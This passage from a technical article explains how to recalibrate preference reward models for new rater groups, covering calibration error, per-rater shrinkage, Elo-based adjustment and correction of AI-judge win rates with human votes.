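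where n is the number of comparisons and P is the win rate in the new group. The 95% interval for k therefore runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, which puts the win rate between 66% and 75%.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the reward gap of the chosen pairs. At a gap of 0.5, the new group splits 57 to 43, and the developer would need about 3,000 comparisons for the same precision. At a gap of 4, about 150 would be enough. The calculation assumes that the 400 votes come from 400 people. If 20 people cast 20 votes each, and their personal factors vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 0.10.

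A developer could also train the assistant on the smaller gaps, which has the same effect as raising the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 0.83. This is right on the vote-counting view, because the new group's votes are closer to even. People who want gaps to measure preference strength would disagree. If the new raters want the same things but make more mistakes, the developer should use the factor to forecast their votes and train the assistant on the original gaps.

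### Why accuracy misses the problem

Multiplying every gap by a positive number never changes which response scores higher. The reward model picks the new group's choice 71% of the time whether it predicts 82% or 71%. Applying the factor does lower the loss, from 0.635 to 0.601. *PEBS* proves that the ranking also stays the same when a correction multiplies a rater's scores by a positive number and adds a constant. In its main experiment, accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both before and after the correction for each rater.

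Accuracy falls from 82% to 71% when the model moves to the new group. This drop is a useful warning, but all three groups in the table would produce it.

Calibration error is a more direct test. It averages the difference between predicted and observed win rates over groups of similar predictions, often ten bins of equal width.

This is easy to get wrong with pairs of responses. Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so a developer may take the probability the model gave to the chosen response and check whether the model ranked that response higher. Shen and colleagues, who ran the label-flipping experiments, point out that this check is circular, because a probability above 50% means by definition that the model ranked the chosen response higher.

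Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives the response it favours an 82% chance of winning in each of 400 pairs, and that response wins 327 times. The faulty method puts those 327 pairs in a bin at 82% with an apparent accuracy of 100%, and the other 73 in a bin at 18% with an apparent accuracy of 0%. This gives a calibration error of 0.18, when it should be about 0.

Shen and colleagues enter each pair twice, once in each order, and record whether the response listed first won. The bin at 82% then holds 400 entries with 327 wins, and the bin at 18% holds 400 entries with 73 wins, so the error is 0. An older method uses the larger of the two probabilities and gives the same total. Entering both orders adds no information, so the developer must still compute standard errors from 400 comparisons.

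A useless model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of 0, so the developer should report the loss as well. Small samples also inflate the error. If 400 comparisons are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model will typically have an error of about 0.05 by chance, nearly half the new group's true error of 0.11 at a gap of 1.5.

### When one factor fails

A single factor fails when the new group is a mixture. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges each comparison either carefully or at random. If a third of the new group's labels are random and the rest follow the reward model's original probabilities, a response that scores 1.5 higher again wins 71% of the votes.

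| Reward gap | Actual win rate | Predicted with k = 0.6 | Factor that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 71% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 83% | 95% | 0.32 |

A factor fitted at a gap of 1.5 gives win probabilities that are much too extreme for clear pairs. The developer can also fit the share of choices made at random, but only with test pairs that cover a wide range of gaps.

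A single factor also fails when the reward model's gaps are on different scales for different subjects. The pooled model, for example, learned gaps of 2 on programming and 0.5 on medicine from raters whose preference strength was 1 on both. A new group with a consistency of 1 on both subjects would choose the better response 73% of the time on each. Fitting k on an even mix of the two subjects gives 0.60, which predicts 77% for programming and 57% for medicine. Separate factors of 0.5 for programming and 2 for medicine correct both predictions, and about 500 comparisons per subject would give each factor a standard error of 10%. The single factor also depends on the mix of prompts, so it would need refitting if users started asking more medical questions, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

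With histogram binning, the developer replaces every prediction in a bin with the new group's win rate for that bin, so there is no need to assume a factor. For the group with coin flips, a prediction of 95% becomes 80% and one of 82% becomes 71%. Each bin needs its own votes, though. With 400 votes, a bin's win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so ten bins at that precision would take 4,000 votes.

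The binned probabilities also can't serve as rewards for training an assistant, though they are suitable for forecasting votes. Suppose A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5. Binning turns each of these gaps into 0.90, which would put A 1.80 ahead of C, but it turns A's original lead of 3 over C into 1.40. No set of scores fits all three gaps.

No positive factor can correct the prediction where the new group prefers the other response. Repeated votes on the same pair can reveal these disagreements. If nine people from the less consistent group judge each pair, their majority will agree with the reward model on about 91% of pairs, and this share will approach 100% as more people vote. In the group with different values, the majority of nine agrees on only 82%, and more votes will not raise this above 83%. If the disagreement is concentrated in a few subjects, the factors fitted to those subjects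 will be close to zero or negative. The developer then has to retrain the reward model on the new group's choices, at least for those subjects.

### How reward models fare on unfamiliar data

Early evidence comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took an existing reward model and a set of English summaries that people had compared, and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

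| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the prompts did little harm, and the calibration error even fell. Translating the responses hurt both measures. The labels came from the English originals, so the experiment tests a change in the text with the same raters. However, the labels may not always fit the translations, since a poor translation can spoil the better of two summaries.

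In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. Light damage made the model overconfident because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With heavy damage, confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on the undamaged text. Calibration error has the same weakness here as before, since a model that has low confidence on every comparison can still be well calibrated.

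They also tried to detect unfamiliar text without any new labels, using

−log( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ).

A randomly chosen pair with translated responses looked more unusual on this measure than a randomly chosen original pair 73% of the time. For pairs with translated prompts, this happened 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The measure may work less well for other reward models because it depends on the level of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

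Three years later, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested transfer between preference datasets that share a broad aim. They trained a small model on part of a dataset, labeled another part with its predicted win probabilities, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. They did this for three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each reward model on the other two datasets in its category.

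On the dataset they were trained on, these reward models fell about 1 percentage point short of a strong model trained on the original labels. On the other datasets, the average shortfall was 6.4 points. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of this to the small model's labels, and the other 5.2 remained after training on the original labels. Multiplying the reward gaps by a positive factor could not recover any of this shortfall.

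They reduced it to 5.45 points with a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal representations close to those it had before training, though training took about 14% longer. Even so, one model trained on HelpSteer3 did 2.6 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data than the small model that had labelled its training pairs.

The datasets differ in prompts, response styles, labelling instructions and raters, and Le and colleagues say they can't separate the effects. They also didn't measure calibration. Still, the results suggest that a developer moving between datasets should expect some changes in order as well as in scale.

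### Adjusting to each new rater

A developer can also fit a factor for each person and, where people have supplied few labels, pull it towards the group average, as an earlier section mentioned. *PEBS* does this with a standard method called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

variance between raters / ( variance between raters + squared standard error of the person's estimate ).

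Suppose that personal factors in the new group average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that one rater's own choices suggest 0.2. If all the comparisons have a gap of 1.5, the formula gives:

| Choices from this rater | Standard error | Weight on the rater's own estimate | Factor after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 17% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 45% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 81% | 0.28 |

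*PEBS* applies the method to 0-to-100 ratings of single responses. It models each rating as slope × reward + offset, fits a slope and an offset for each rater, and shrinks both. For 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting a person's ratings was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everybody, 23.7 with a separate fit per person, and 23.3 with shrinkage, which is 8.6% lower than with the common fit.

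Most of this gain is irrelevant to reward gaps because it comes from the offsets, which cancel when the same person compares two responses. Shrinking only the offsets improved predictions by 7.5%, while shrinking only the slopes improved them by 0.7%. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs still fell by 5.7%, but the typical pair hardly changed and a minority of raters accounted for the improvement. The paper attributes this improvement to raters with unusual offsets, which is puzzling if offsets cancel within a pair.

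The method also barely helped with the direct comparisons in MultiPref. The paper's formula for using a small pilot to forecast the benefit predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. According to the paper, its statistical assumptions don't fit such data. Shrinkage is a sensible default for new raters, but there is little evidence so far that it improves win probabilities.

In the PRISM results, shrinkage beat the common fit once a rater had supplied five ratings, while separate fits needed about 20. With three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common fit. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Shrinkage moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, so if a minority supplies fewer ratings than others, the method will discount its differences most.

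Demographic information can't replace a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, only gender was reliably related to the fitted values, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. The earlier PRISM analyses gave conflicting results on whether older participants are more consistent, so a developer should not infer a factor for a new group from its members' ages.

### Matching a public leaderboard

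A developer without new labels might use public votes. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard gives each chat system an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which

expected win rate = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400) ).

A difference of 100 rating points means a win rate of 64%, the same as a reward gap of 0.58.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) noticed in *CHARM* that reward models gave very high scores to some systems that Arena users ranked lower. The most overrated system they found was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had itself gone through preference training. They generated responses to 20,000 prompts from this model and from GPT-4o-mini, then looked for a single number to add to all the Gemma scores so that the average predicted win rate matched the one implied by the Elo ratings. They relabelled the pairs using the adjusted scores and trained the reward model further on the new labels.

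Adding a constant shifts every reward gap by the same amount, while a multiplier rescales the gaps. If the reward model prefers one system by 2 on every prompt and Arena users are evenly split, adding −2 fixes the average, but a multiplier would have to be 0 to do the same. Matching the average win rate doesn't determine the right scale, however. Suppose the reward model puts Gemma ahead by 3 on half the prompts and behind by 1 on the rest, and Arena users are evenly split overall. Adding −1 gives gaps of 2 and −2, or win rates of 88% and 12%, which average 50%. Actual rates of 62% and 38% would also average 50%, so a developer who matches Elo ratings this way could still have gaps four times too large.

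The ranking of responses did improve. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the largest mismatch, rose from 68.7 to 73.9 on the chat part of RM-Bench after training on the adjusted labels, but only to 68.9 after training on the unadjusted ones. A reward model with a small initial mismatch gained nothing. Fitting a separate number for each of six prompt categories added another 0.9 points to the overall score. The mismatch was nearly three times as large for factual questions as for mathematics, which again favours correcting by subject.

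The adjustment penalises everything the overrated system does, whether or not users dislike it. Before the adjustment, bold text appeared 1.24 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones, and afterwards 0.87 times as often. For emojis, the ratio fell from 2.38 to 0.61. Zhu and colleagues regard this as removing a bias towards style. But the Elo ratings contain no information about emojis, so we can't tell from them whether Arena users wanted the preference reversed or only reduced.

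### Correcting an AI judge with a few human votes

Sometimes the developer needs only one number for the new group, such as how often its members prefer a new assistant to the old one. An AI judge can estimate it, and a small sample of human votes can correct the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this.

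Suppose the judge prefers the new assistant on 80% of prompts. On a random sample that people have also judged, people prefer the new assistant on 75% of the prompts where the judge does, and on 55% of those where the judge prefers the old one. The corrected win rate is

0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 55% = 71%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no other standard estimator has a smaller variance than this one. A simpler method subtracts the judge's average error on the sample, which is 9 points here. An older formula from medical testing, which corrects for the judge's error rates, also gives 71%. But it divides by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is only 0.16 here, so it magnifies small sampling errors.

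They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of systems, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two GPT models acted as judges, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the sample. For three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the uncorrected 90% confidence interval essentially never contained the true win rate over 1,000 random splits. The intervals from the best corrections contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the older formula.

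The corrections removed the judge's bias, but the AI verdicts seem to have added no precision. An ordinary interval based on the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges predicted individual votes poorly, and no judge can predict them very well on Arena data. An earlier section estimated that a judge who always knew the majority's choice would match single votes at most about 78% of the time. Such a judge would narrow the interval by only about 15%. The correction is more useful on questions where people mostly agree.

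It also requires the human votes to come from a random sample of the relevant prompts and people. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the population, such as a launch in a new country, to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a developer launching in a new country needs votes from people there.
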